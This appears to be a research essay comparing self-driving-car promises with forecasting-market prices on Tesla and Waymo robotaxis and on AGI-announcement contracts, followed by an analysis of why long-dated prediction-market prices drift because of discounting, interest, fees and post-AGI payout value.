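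Other companies missed dates too. General Motors planned a driverless taxi service for 2019 through its subsidiary Cruise, which didn't carry members of the public without a driver until 2022. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, started a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018 but kept safety drivers in the cars. It opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020.

Good Judgment (2018), a forecasting company, resolved Yes a question on whether Waymo would launch a public driverless service before July 2018. The question closed that March, presumably because Waymo was already giving driverless rides to a small group of early users. Waymo either met the deadline or missed it by more than two years, depending on what counts as "open to the public".

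In January 2025, Musk promised that Tesla would start a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June. Tesla started one on 22 June, with about ten cars. According to S&P Global, rides cost $4.20, invitations went largely to Tesla's prominent online supporters, and a Tesla employee sat in the passenger seat as a safety monitor. Sherwood News described a video in which a monitor stopped a robotaxi heading for the same parking space as a reversing delivery truck.

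### Metaculus forecasts

Within days of Musk's 2015 prediction, Metaculus posted a question about fully autonomous cars that covered almost the same period. The community gave a 35% chance in *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), which resolved No. The forecasters were too optimistic, but much less so than Musk. Their forecast has a Brier score of 0.12, while a 90% forecast based on his prediction would have scored 0.81.

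Later questions also resolved No, though forecasters made their last predictions when the answer was nearly obvious. Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series*, asked whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by 27 May 2024, and the community forecast was 1% when the question closed. Amazon's Zoox opened a robotaxi service there in September 2025, more than 15 months after the deadline.

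The community also finished at 1% on Metaculus' *will an ordinary person be able to take a self-driving taxi* (2022), about a rush-hour trip from Oakland to San Francisco on 1 January 2024. Metaculus' score for this question covers the whole year's forecasts and corresponds to an average of about 12%, so the community was sceptical well before the end.

Metaculus forecasters were much less certain about dates. In December 2024, their median forecast for when self-driving taxis would be available to the site's own users was November 2026, and the middle half of the probability ran from June 2025 to November 2028. Waymo was already selling rides in three large US cities.

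### Six Polymarket contracts on one launch

Polymarket listed contracts on whether Tesla would launch "a fully driverless taxi service" by various deadlines. A contract resolved Yes if, by its deadline, members of the public could summon and ride in a Tesla that no human was actively controlling, on board or remotely. Someone could be in the car for emergencies, but not in the driver's seat or any other position to take control. Services open only to invited testers did not count.

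Less than two weeks before the first deadline, 30 June 2025, the price was 14% and traders had put in under $500,000. Musk then called the contract a "money-making opportunity", according to Electrek's *Elon Musk said to bet on Tesla delivering Robotaxi in June*. Trading passed $7 million. When Tesla launched the service on 22 June, the price fell because an invitation-only launch didn't meet the rules. On the last day, the price was 2% or less.

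One account had bought 420,000 Yes shares at about 12 cents each, roughly $50,000 in total. Musk knew more about the launch than almost any trader, but anyone who followed his advice and kept their Yes shares lost money.

| Deadline | Amount traded | Earlier Yes price | Last known Yes price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | $7.2 million | 14% in mid-June | 2% or less |
| 31 July 2025 | $2 million | 21% on 30 June | 0.1 cents |
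| 31 August 2025 | $457,000 | Not known | 0.1 to 0.4 cents |
| 31 October 2025 | $12 million | Not known | 99.9 cents |
| 31 December 2025 | $2 million | Not known | 99.9 cents |
| 30 June 2026 | $182,000 | Not known | 99.9 cents |

Tesla opened its robotaxi app to the public in early September 2025, according to the OECD's *Tesla Opens Robotaxi App to Public Amid Safety and Regulatory Concerns* (2025). The last trades Struct lists for the October contract and the two with later deadlines date from about that month, all at 99.9 cents for Yes. All three almost certainly resolved Yes, even though Tesla still had monitors in the cars.

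The six contracts drew nearly $24 million, far more than the AGI contracts with known volumes, but they amount to a single test of forecasting because they all depended on when Tesla opened the app to everyone. By then, the first three deadlines had passed, and only the other three contracts could resolve Yes.

### How other markets treated the safety monitor

Manifold's markets had stricter rules about the safety monitor. *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?* required a level 4 service with no safety driver by the end of June 2025. The price was 24% on 25 May, and the market resolved No. *Will Tesla have driverless ride-hailing in the US by end of year?* (2025) required 10,000 rides with no human available as a backup. It also resolved No, in January 2026, although Polymarket's traders had treated the same service as driverless since September.

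Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025) has a long set of rules about monitors in the passenger seat, which its creator had not expected. A car could not count as level 4 if the monitor had to watch the road with a finger on an emergency brake, but it could still count if the monitor had only a button for requesting a stop when it was safe. It didn't matter whether the monitor had ever used the brake, since a car that would hit a child who ran into the road needs a monitor even if no child ever does.

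Nobody outside Tesla could easily check what its cars were capable of at the time, so the market's creator allowed up to a year to find out. In November 2025, Musk said Tesla might be "within a few months of having unsupervised autonomy solved". The creator took this as an admission that the cars had not reached level 4 in August. The price was 12% in May 2025 and 9% a year later, when the market was still open. Under the creator's rules, any uncertainty remaining on 22 June 2026 would count towards No.

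Kalshi's contract required only that Tesla release its robotaxi service to the public before 2026. Trusted Local News' *Is the Tesla robotaxi public release coming soon?* put the price above 70% for most of May 2025. Barchart reported a price of 68% in about August, and Quiver Quantitative reported 80% around the start of September.

In May 2025, traders gave Kalshi's loosely worded contract more than a 70% chance and Manifold's level 4 market 12%. The deadlines differed by four months, but most of the gap probably came from the wording. Tesla opened the service to the public that year, but the evidence that it had reached level 4 by August is weak. Traders seem to have distinguished between launching a service and building a car that needs no supervision, which Musk often failed to do in his promises.

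### Contracts on unsupervised driving

Polymarket also had a contract on whether Tesla would launch "unsupervised full self driving" by the end of 2025. For the 2026 deadlines, the rules of Polymarket's *Tesla launches unsupervised full self driving (FSD) by...?* required cars that needed no continuous supervision, in person or remote. Tesla also had to make the feature "broadly accessible", for example through a public taxi service.

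With six months left, the 2025 contract traded at 59%. Molla's *After Tesla earnings, prediction markets think unsupervised FSD is less likely* reports that the price had been fairly high until the Austin launch showed that Tesla still needed monitors. Although Musk said on a later earnings call that Tesla now had "clarity" on achieving unsupervised driving, the price fell to its lowest since the contract opened in May.

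The contract must have resolved No, because traders were still betting on the same milestone in 2026. On 12 January, the price was 29% for the end of March and 44% for the end of June.

Ten days later, Tesla started offering public rides in Austin with no monitor in the car, and a Manifold market about Tesla's first robotaxi fare resolved Yes. By about February, Polymarket's prices had risen to 53% for March and 71% for June, according to *Tesla Unsupervised FSD Launch Timeline Forecast*. They weren't close to 100%, perhaps because too few cars were running without monitors for the service to count as "broadly accessible". One Manifold trader counted at most seven by about March.

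These are the readings with a known price and a known time to the deadline:

| Contract | Venue | Yes price | Time left | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless service by June 2025 | Polymarket | 14% | About 2 weeks | No | 0.02 |
| Driverless service by July 2025 | Polymarket | 21% | 1 month | No | 0.04 |
| Level 4 service in Austin by June 2025 | Manifold | 24% | 5 weeks | No | 0.06 |
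| Level 4 service by August 2025 | Manifold | 12% | 14 weeks | Still open in May 2026 | 0.01 if No |
| Public release before 2026 | Kalshi | 68% | About 4 months | Not known | 0.10 if Yes |
| Unsupervised driving by end of 2025 | Polymarket | 59% | 6 months | No | 0.35 |
| Unsupervised driving by March 2026 | Polymarket | 29% | 11 weeks | Not known | 0.08 if No |
| Unsupervised driving by June 2026 | Polymarket | 44% | 24 weeks | Not known | 0.19 if No |

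Tesla expanded its robotaxi service much faster later in 2026. By August, its Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September, Musk sent dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, onto Austin's streets (Fortune, 2026). The same day, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven a million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

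In November, Tesla started selling Cybercabs to some customers, according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). On 2 December, it announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this figure may include supervised driving. By then, Cybercabs were carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas, and service in Miami was due to start on 10 December.

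### Why launches slip when demonstrations succeed

A demonstration can succeed even if the car makes mistakes far too often for a taxi service. Suppose it makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles on average. A 15-mile demonstration would have no dangerous mistakes 98.5% of the time, but a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would make about 100 of them daily. When Tesla was hoping to go from ten cars in Austin to thousands across the country, Fortune (2025) wrote that each added car creates more opportunities for rare failures.

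Showing that such failures are rare enough also takes a lot of driving. The creator of the Manifold level 4 market put the human rate at about one non-fatal crash every 500,000 miles and one death every 100 million. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once every 500,000 miles, a company would need about 1.5 million miles without a crash. Ten cars driving 100 miles a day would take about four years to cover that distance.

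The company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to demonstrate safety by that measure. Even Waymo had driven only 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Companies can also learn from near misses and simulations, so they don't have to wait that long, but a few weeks of trouble-free rides are weak evidence of safety.

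Even when the cars are ready, the law can delay a launch. Texas has relatively lenient rules, which is partly why Tesla started there. California requires 50,000 supervised test miles before it will permit driverless service, and Tesla reported none in 2025, according to Polymarket's *Will Tesla launch robotaxis in California by June 30?* (2025). That contract traded at 13% in May 2026. Traders could see from public mileage records that the deadline was unrealistic, without having to judge Tesla's software.

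Companies also take on more liability when they remove the driver. At level 2, the driver is responsible for watching the road. From level 3 up, the manufacturer can be responsible for what the car does while it is driving itself. A company may therefore keep selling a level 2 system even after its software can drive without supervision most of the time.

Regulators can also withdraw permission. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Forecasters who relied on how well Cruise's cars usually drove would not have predicted either decision.

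Companies open robotaxi services one area at a time. Waymo started admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). People in San Diego and Tampa who hadn't signed up early had to wait until 14 October, when Waymo opened the service to everyone there (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

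### The evidence from Waymo's growth

Waymo's recent growth is a reason not to assume that driverless cars will always be late. Its cars drove 50.7 million miles without a human driver from April to June 2026, nearly a fifth of their total since 2020. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, or about 51,000 a day. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company added that area within a week in late October.

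A forecaster who extrapolated from a decade of delays would have been much too pessimistic about 2026. Once a company has shown that its cars are safe in a few cities, it can reuse the software and the safety record elsewhere. Tesla's mileage rose quickly too once it removed the monitors. In one October week, its cars drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin, more than Waymo's weekly average there in the spring. Nationally, Waymo was still driving about seven times as far as Tesla, although Musk said the race "was never a real contest".

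It is harder to tell whether traders anticipated Waymo's growth. Manifold's *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi* stood at 73% on 30 November 2024, a month before its deadline, but its outcome is unknown. Waymo served only a few cities then, so a Yes would have depended heavily on Chinese services. Most of the money bet on robotaxi contracts went into those about Tesla, which made bolder promises than Waymo but ran a much smaller service.

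### Whether the prices were too optimistic

The promises were clearly too optimistic, but there is only weak evidence that the prices were too. Four contracts in the table, priced at 14%, 21%, 24% and 59%, certainly or almost certainly resolved No. If those prices were right and the contracts were independent, the chance of all four resolving No would be about 21%. Because the contracts all depended on Tesla's progress, a run of No outcomes was more likely than that.

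The sample may also make the prices look more optimistic than they were. Three Polymarket contracts almost certainly paid Yes, but their earlier prices are missing. If those prices were 40% or 50%, traders underestimated the chance of a public launch by the later deadlines. The 59% price for unsupervised driving is the best evidence of excessive optimism. It was also the price read furthest in advance among the contracts known to have resolved No, but one such price is not enough evidence that long-range prices are generally too high.

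These delays are most relevant to contracts that require AI to work reliably in the real world, without supervision and at scale. None of the open AGI contracts described earlier requires this. The Manifold and Metaculus contracts depend on tests, and two of Metaculus's tests can be passed with one answer in ten wrong. A taxi service could not keep operating if it made dangerous mistakes on one trip in ten. AI would face many of the same obstacles as robotaxis in doing most people's jobs, so traders in a contract on when that will happen would have good reason to allow for delays.

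The robotaxi record gives little reason to expect later dates for contracts on capability alone, especially since forecasters in the older Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark progress. Kalshi's AGI contracts need only a company's statement to resolve Yes. Tesla said it had launched its robotaxi service on 22 June 2025, while traders were lowering the price of the contract on whether a driverless service open to the public existed. A contract that depended only on Tesla's statement could have paid Yes that day.

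## Dated AGI-announcement contracts that have expired

Contracts on AGI announcements depend only on a company's statement. The earliest have expired, and others will by the end of December 2026. These contracts are the closest thing to a resolved record on AGI dates, but there are very few of them, and when a contract that always traded at a low price resolves No, that is weak evidence that the price was accurate.

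### The contracts and their prices

Polymarket's 2025 contract would resolve Yes if OpenAI or an official representative announced by 31 December that the company had created an AGI. Polymarket would rely mainly on official information from OpenAI to settle the contract, but could also use a consensus of credible reporting. According to Struct, the contract drew $358,000 in volume from about 1,000 traders, and the last Yes shares sold for 0.1 cents. The contract almost certainly resolved No.

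The 2026 contract has the same wording but a deadline one year later. Polymarket opened it on 28 October 2025, while the earlier one was still trading. By about 11 June 2026, 504 traders had traded $78,000 on it, less than a quarter of the earlier contract's volume. Kalshi also has a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI, with the same deadline.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* had looser rules, which accepted a claim by a top executive and named Sam Altman and Greg Brockman as examples. An early trade pushed the price from 23% to 15%. One trader thought a claim unlikely because OpenAI reportedly needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI. Another replied that somebody only had to claim it.

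Kalshi also had a series of contracts on whether any company would announce AGI by a given deadline. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) has a deadline of 1 July 2026 in its title, but the five prices it lists are all for 2028 or later. The first, 62%, is the price for an announcement before 2031, though a reader could mistake it for the chance of one by July 2026.

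The July 2026 contract probably resolved No. Kalshi's contract on an announcement before 2029 was still trading at 64% around June, so no announcement had qualified by then.

| Contract | Venue | Deadline | Volume | Known Yes prices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | Polymarket | 31 December 2025 | $358,000 | 0.1 cents in the final trades | No, judging by its final trades |
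| OpenAI or a top executive claims AGI in 2025 | Manifold | 31 December 2025 | Not known | 23%, then 15%, in early trading | Not known |
| Any company announces AGI before July 2026 | Kalshi | 30 June 2026 | Not known | Not known | Probably No |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | 31 December 2026 | $78,000 by June 2026 | 11% to 15% in late 2025, 14% in mid-May 2026 | Due at the end of December |
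| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Kalshi | 31 December 2026 | Not known | 11% to 15% in late 2025, 15% in April 2026 | Due at the end of December |

The prices from late 2025 come from The Information, which gave one range for both venues. If the two 2026 contracts resolve No, all these prices will have Brier scores between about 0.01 and 0.02. Those scores are close to a perfect 0, but someone who forecast 5% without knowing anything about OpenAI would do better, scoring 0.0025.

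The prices also hardly moved, which is odd. Without news, the price of a deadline contract should fall as the time left for the event runs out. Suppose the price was 13% with a year left and traders thought an announcement equally likely in every month. By mid-May, with seven and a half months left, the price should have fallen to about 8%, but it was 14%. Either traders had come to think an announcement was about 70% more likely in any given month, or too few people were trading to bring the price down.

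Very few people were trading. One list of 50 Polymarket trades from May covers about three days, with Yes prices between 10.6 and 15 cents. One account made 16 of the 50 trades. Another account bought No twice for a total of about $2,770, roughly three times the value of all the other trades combined. In early June, the contract had $9,139 in liquidity, the money available to trade against.

Someone certain that OpenAI would not announce AGI could have bought No at about 86 cents in mid-May and earned 16% in under eight months. That is a good return even after allowing for the cost of locking up money, so the price probably included some real doubt about what OpenAI would say or how Polymarket would rule.

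### How little a run of No outcomes shows

It is tempting to conclude from these outcomes that traders were too excited about AGI. But a contract priced at 12 cents should resolve No 88% of the time. If five independent contracts all traded at 12 cents and the price was right, the chance of five No outcomes would be

0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53

so an unbroken run of No would be slightly more likely than not. It takes 24 such contracts, all resolving No, before the probability of the run falls below 5%, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. With one independent contract a year, that would take until the middle of the century.

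Five No outcomes don't rule out much higher probabilities either. If the true chance of a Yes was 45% each time, five Nos in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. With only two independent cases, such as OpenAI in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026, two Nos would happen about 5% of the time even if the true chance of a Yes was 77%.

Another way to measure the evidence is to compare two estimates of the chance of a Yes, 12% and 4%. Each No favours the 4% estimate by a factor of 0.96/0.88, or about 1.09, and five of them favour it by about 1.5. A single Yes would favour the 12% estimate by a factor of three, which would outweigh several years of Nos. An analyst who judges the prices just before the first announcement could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who judges them just after.

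Counting every deadline in a series makes the record look longer than it is. For example, traders at the start of a year might price an announcement at 3 cents by the end of March, 6 by June, 9 by September and 12 by December. All four contracts concern the same announcement, so if the December contract resolves No, the other three must have resolved No as well. The chance of four No outcomes is therefore 88%, the same as for the December contract alone. Treating the contracts as independent events would put it at about 73%.

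The Polymarket and Kalshi contracts on OpenAI before 2027 are also nearly the same bet. They could resolve differently if the venues disagree about what counts as an announcement, but that difference would only be evidence about the rulings. The any-company contract overlaps with both, since an OpenAI announcement in the first half of 2026 could have settled all three as Yes. The five contracts in the table therefore amount to at most two or three separate tests, and even those all depended on how fast AI was improving.

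### Prices for neighbouring deadlines

Comparing the prices of contracts with different deadlines can reveal inconsistencies before any of the contracts resolves. An announcement before April 2028 is also an announcement before July 2028, so the July contract should always cost at least as much as the April contract, but on 28 March 2026 it was cheaper.

| Any company announces AGI before | Price on 28 March 2026 | Price in about June 2026 |
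|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | 51% | Not known |
| July 2028 | 48% | Not known |
| January 2029 | 56% | 64% |
| January 2030 | 57% | 71% |
| January 2031 | 62% | 73% |

At the March prices, someone could have bought Yes for July at 48 cents and No for April at 49 cents, 97 cents in total. At least one of the two would pay a dollar, and both would if the announcement came between the two deadlines. If no announcement came, the trader would wait two years to make 3 cents, a return of about 1.5% a year. PredictMarketCap also doesn't show what a buyer would have paid, and a gap of a few cents between buying and selling prices would have eliminated the profit. The 3-point error is more likely due to thin trading than to any belief about the spring of 2028.

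The prices for the later deadlines didn't break any rule, but the timing they implied changed strangely between March and June. In March, they implied a 1% chance that the first announcement would come in 2029 and a 5% chance that it would come in 2030. By June, those figures were 7% and 2%. It is hard to think of news that would make 2029 seven times as likely and 2030 less than half as likely. A few trades could completely change the small differences between neighbouring prices, so those differences are very weak evidence of which year traders favoured.

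Kalshi's prices for OpenAI alone were much more consistent. In about April 2026, Solflare showed them at 15% for an AGI announcement before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. These prices implied a 13% chance (11/85) of an announcement in 2027 if there had been none by the end of 2026. If there was still none by the end of 2027, the chance over the next two years was 18/74, or about 13% a year. Traders may have had good reasons to expect a constant rate, but someone with no view on the timing would have set the same prices.

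The two Kalshi series are less consistent with each other. Around the start of April, the price for an announcement by any company was 25 points higher than the price for OpenAI with deadlines in early 2028, but only 13 points higher with a 2030 deadline. OpenAI's price was 18 points higher for 2030 than for early 2028, while the any-company price was only 6 points higher. For both series to be right, at least 12 of OpenAI's 18 points had to come from cases in which another company had already announced AGI by early 2028. That could happen if OpenAI were reluctant to announce first but quick to follow. A simpler explanation is that different people were trading each contract and hardly anyone was comparing them.

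The June price of the 2030 contract for any company was 27 points higher than the April price of the one for OpenAI. About half of that gap came from the rise in the any-company price between March and June.

### Forecasting what a company will say

A company can announce AGI without having built it, or build it and say nothing. The price of an announcement contract therefore combines a forecast of the technology with a forecast of what the company will say, much as the olympiad prices combined an AI's ability with the ruling on it. For example, two traders could both arrive at a price of 14%. The first thinks OpenAI has a 70% chance of building AGI in time, a 20% chance of announcing it if it does, and no chance of announcing it falsely. The second puts the chance of AGI at 10%, and the chance of an announcement at 50% if OpenAI builds it and 10% if it doesn't. When the contract resolves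 No, the first trader's probability that OpenAI built AGI should fall only to 65%, and the second's to about 6%, so they still disagree about as much as before on whether OpenAI built it.

A company's reasons for announcing AGI can change even if its technology doesn't. OpenAI's deal with Microsoft used to contain clauses that AGI would trigger, but a renegotiation in April 2026 removed them, according to Polymarket. Miller (2026), in *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*, called this a pivotal change in the companies' relationship. Yet the price of a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI in 2026 was 15% on Kalshi before the change and 14% on Polymarket a few weeks after it. Traders may have thought the clauses were unimportant, or they may not have been paying attention.

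At the GPT-6 Astra briefing in September 2026, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also expected people to look back and say that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model, as Information Age reported. A reporter asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

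Journalists who attended the briefing or read about it disagreed on whether OpenAI had announced AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Brockman had told reporters Astra qualified as AGI. Android Authority wrote that OpenAI wasn't officially calling it that, and Gizmodo thought the company had come about as close as it could to announcing AGI without doing so.

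Brockman's remarks would probably have been enough for a Yes in Manifold's 2025 market, because he is one of the executives named in its rules. Polymarket's 2026 rules are more ambiguous. A company president is plausibly an "official representative", but it is again unclear whether a personal belief counts as an announcement. The backup source, a consensus of credible reporting, doesn't help when the reports disagree. No seems the better reading unless OpenAI says something plainer before the end of December. Kalshi's OpenAI contract uses OpenAI as its only source, so the briefing is even less likely to lead to a Yes there.

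Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already been more direct. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the remark in March and noted that nobody could agree on what it meant. Read literally, it seems to meet the terms of Kalshi's any-company contract. But "we" could mean Nvidia, the industry or humanity, and Huang was speaking on a podcast. Traders were still buying and selling the later deadlines in June, so Kalshi evidently either didn't count the remark or hadn't yet opened the contract when he made it.

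In March, Huang's standard for AGI was whether an AI could create a $1 billion company. Huang didn't mention that test when he credited Astra with AGI in September, according to Roytburg. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, since OpenAI had trained the model on Nvidia's chips. The economist Basil Halperin said the world had "absolutely" not achieved AGI by the stricter standard of matching a well-educated adult.

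Investors seem to have learned little from Huang's declarations. Nvidia's shares fell 0.3% after his March declaration and 2% on the first trading day after the September one. Shares in companies that depend heavily on OpenAI rose in September, but an analyst attributed this to Astra putting OpenAI back in the lead. If so, investors were reacting to the model's performance, which Kalshi's and Polymarket's announcement contracts don't measure.

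## What a price means when payment is years away

In May 2026, someone who bought No on OpenAI announcing AGI that year had to wait less than eight months for payment. On Kalshi's contract for an announcement by any company before 2031, the wait is more than four years. Premise 4 is that a long-dated price means the same thing as a short-dated one. Because money tied up for years can't earn a return elsewhere, that premise depends on how wrong a price must be before traders can profit by correcting it.

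### The prices nobody profits from correcting

Let *p* be the true probability of Yes, and let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar paid at settlement. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere and settlement is four years away, *d* is 1/1.05⁴, or 0.823.

A Yes share pays a dollar with probability *p*, so it is worth *pd* today, and a trader gains by buying it only below that price. A No share is worth (1 − *p*)*d*. Because No costs a dollar minus the Yes price, buying No is worthwhile only if the Yes price is above 1 − (1 − *p*)*d*. Between those limits, neither purchase beats leaving the money where it was:

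*pd* ≤ Yes price ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)*d*

If payment is four years away and traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, the price of an event with a 5% chance can be anywhere from 4.1 to 21.8 cents without giving them a reason to trade. At a price of 20 cents, for example, a trader who knows the true chance can buy No for 80 cents and get back 95 cents on average. That is a return of only 4.4% a year, less than the 5% available elsewhere, so the price can stay four times too high.

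For an event with a 50% chance, the price could be anywhere from 41.1 to 58.9 cents. This range is as wide as the one for the 5% event, because the width is always 1 − *d*, here 17.7 cents. But it extends equally far above and below 50 cents, while a long-dated price for an unlikely event has much more room to be too high than too low. At 10% a year instead of 5%, the price of the 5% event could be anywhere from 3.4 to 35.1 cents.

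Deadline contracts can pay Yes holders early but pay No holders only at the deadline, which raises the bottom of the price range. If the 50% chance is spread evenly over the four years, Yes buyers wait less on average and can pay up to 45.4 cents, while the top of the range stays at 58.9 cents.

Gaps of this kind can persist even in popular markets. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten in early 2024, a reader noted that Yes on Joe Biden winning the presidential election cost 37 cents on Polymarket and No cost 53 cents on PredictIt. Buying both would turn 90 cents into a dollar by the end of the year, before fees. Another reader, who had made a similar trade, said the drawbacks were opening accounts on two sites, dealing with the tax, and not having the money in the stock market.

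### Why long-dated prices drift towards the middle

A price can persist anywhere in the range, but Page and Clemen (2013) argue in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* that it will tend to settle too close to 50 cents. In their model, traders have different beliefs and limited budgets, and each trader either stakes the whole budget on Yes or No or stays out.

Suppose Yes costs 80 cents and traders want 10% more than their stake back on average to compensate for the delay. They buy Yes only if they think its chance is above 88% (80 × 1.1), and No only if they think the chance of Yes is below 78% (100 − 20 × 1.1). The delay therefore keeps out people whose estimates are up to 8 points above the price, but only up to 2 points below it. If beliefs cluster around a single peak, as they usually do, Yes loses more buyers than No and the price falls. Below 50 cents,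 the reverse happens and the price rises. When Page and Clemen simulated markets with 10,000 traders, delay moved prices towards the middle, most strongly when they were near zero or a dollar.

Page and Clemen then tested the idea on 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets from Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007 and lasted about seven months on average. They grouped markets that depended on the same event, such as the 2004 presidential election, and drew only ten trades at a time from each group so that the busiest events could not dominate the sample.

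| Intrade price | How often Yes happened, all markets | How often Yes happened, political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

The bias was stronger when settlement was more than 100 days away, in both political and other markets. This agrees with the slopes above 1 that Le measured on Kalshi two decades later.

Delay is probably not the whole explanation, though. If waiting alone made an event with a 15.3% chance trade at 20 cents, traders would have to want a return of about 11% a year, even if every trade took place seven months before settlement. Most trades took place later, so the required return would be higher. Page and Clemen found something similar when they used the later half of the data to test a strategy of buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below. It earned 9.55% on average, and a trader would have had to discount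 the future at 25% a year to find it worthless. They also acknowledge that prices might improve near settlement because traders know more by then.

The model also fails at extreme prices. It implies that nobody should buy a one-year contract at 97 cents when a savings account pays 5%, but people on Intrade did. Page and Clemen suggest that some traders enjoy gambling or want to send the public a message through the price. If ordinary investors leave long-dated markets, these traders will have more influence on prices. The longest market in the Intrade data lasted 649 days, which is too short to measure the bias at four years.

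### Interest, fees, early selling and loans

A venue can shrink the range by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi currently pays eligible US users 3.5% a year on both cash and positions if their average balance is at least $250. The rate was 4.05% when Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design* announced the scheme, and the company can change it at any time. At 3.5%, waiting costs a trader who could earn 5% elsewhere only about 1.5% a year. The range for an event four years away with a 5% chance of happening then shrinks to roughly 4.7 to 10.5 cents.

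Polymarket has paid 4% a year to holders of certain long-dated contracts, to keep their prices accurate, it says. But in about March 2026, the eligible contracts covered 13 political events, such as the 2028 presidential election, and none covered AI. Anyone holding a Polymarket AGI contract then was giving up all the interest their money could have earned elsewhere.

Intrade paid a bank rate of interest on balances above $20,000, but this did not solve the problem. Page and Clemen suggest that skilled traders may want a much higher return than a bank pays. A trader who earns 2% on each trade makes over 10% in five trades, and loses that opportunity by locking the money up for a year.

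Fees widen the range at both ends. Since 20 November 2026, Polymarket has charged 0.05 × price × (1 − price) per share on technology contracts, and only the trader who accepts an existing offer pays. The multiplier was previously 0.04, and these contracts had no fee before 30 March. A 2022 Kalshi filing used the same formula with a multiplier of 0.07 and listed no fee at settlement. According to the trading site River Markets, Kalshi still used 0.07 in 2026 and charged people who post offers about a quarter as much.

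These are the ranges for a contract four years from settlement if traders want 5% a year and accept existing offers:

| Terms | True chance 5% | True chance 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No interest or fees | 4.1 to 21.8 cents | 41.1 to 58.9 cents |
| Polymarket, AI contract | 3.9 to 22.7 cents | 39.9 to 60.1 cents |
| Kalshi | 4.4 to 11.2 cents | 45.4 to 54.6 cents |

Interest matters much more than fees, so the same long-dated price deserves more trust on Kalshi than on Polymarket, other things being equal.

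Traders can sell a contract before it settles. Someone who buys No at 85 cents and sells at 90 within a year makes a 5.9% profit. But the next buyer will also want a return for waiting. If everyone agrees that the chance of Yes is 5% and wants 5% a year, No is worth 78.2 cents with four years left and 82.1 cents with three. That increase is the 5% traders already wanted, so being able to sell early doesn't make the original purchase more attractive. Early selling narrows the range only when a trader expects news, or expects other people to notice the mistake soon.

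Loans, which Manifold's founder suggested, would also reduce the waiting cost. Mana can't go into a savings account, so the cost of waiting on Manifold is the other bets a trader misses. If Manifold lent back half of the stake without interest until settlement, the trader could bet that half elsewhere. With the other half still losing 5% a year, the range for the 5% event would run from 4.5 to 14.2. A loan for the whole stake would remove the waiting cost, but the venue would risk lending to traders who lose and can't repay.

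Another reader in the Astral Codex Ten comments proposed letting people bet with future play money. If 10 units today were worth 100 in 2050, a trader would need to set aside only 10 now for a bet of 100 that settles then. This would work like paying interest, but the venue would have to choose the exchange rate or let traders set it.

### What winnings are worth after AGI

A reader objected that no exchange rate could compensate someone for a bet that pays out after AI has destroyed humanity. In a milder version, AGI makes everyone so rich that a few extra dollars hardly matter. Either way, people who expect AGI soon have little reason to buy Yes, so the price of Yes will be too low.

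To see how much too low, let *w* be the value of a dollar if Yes happens compared with its value if Yes doesn't happen. Leave the wait aside for a moment. Someone who buys Yes gains a dollar minus the price if AGI arrives, but each dollar gained is worth only *w*. The trader breaks even when

price / (1 − price) = *w* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The odds implied by the price are the true odds multiplied by *w*. If a dollar would be worth half as much after AGI (*w* = 0.5), a 50% chance gives a price of 33 cents. With a four-year wait at 5% a year, the price could be anywhere from 27.4 to 45.2 cents, so even the highest price that could persist is below the true probability. As *w* approaches zero, Yes becomes almost worthless at any probability, so a low price is no evidence that AGI is unlikely.

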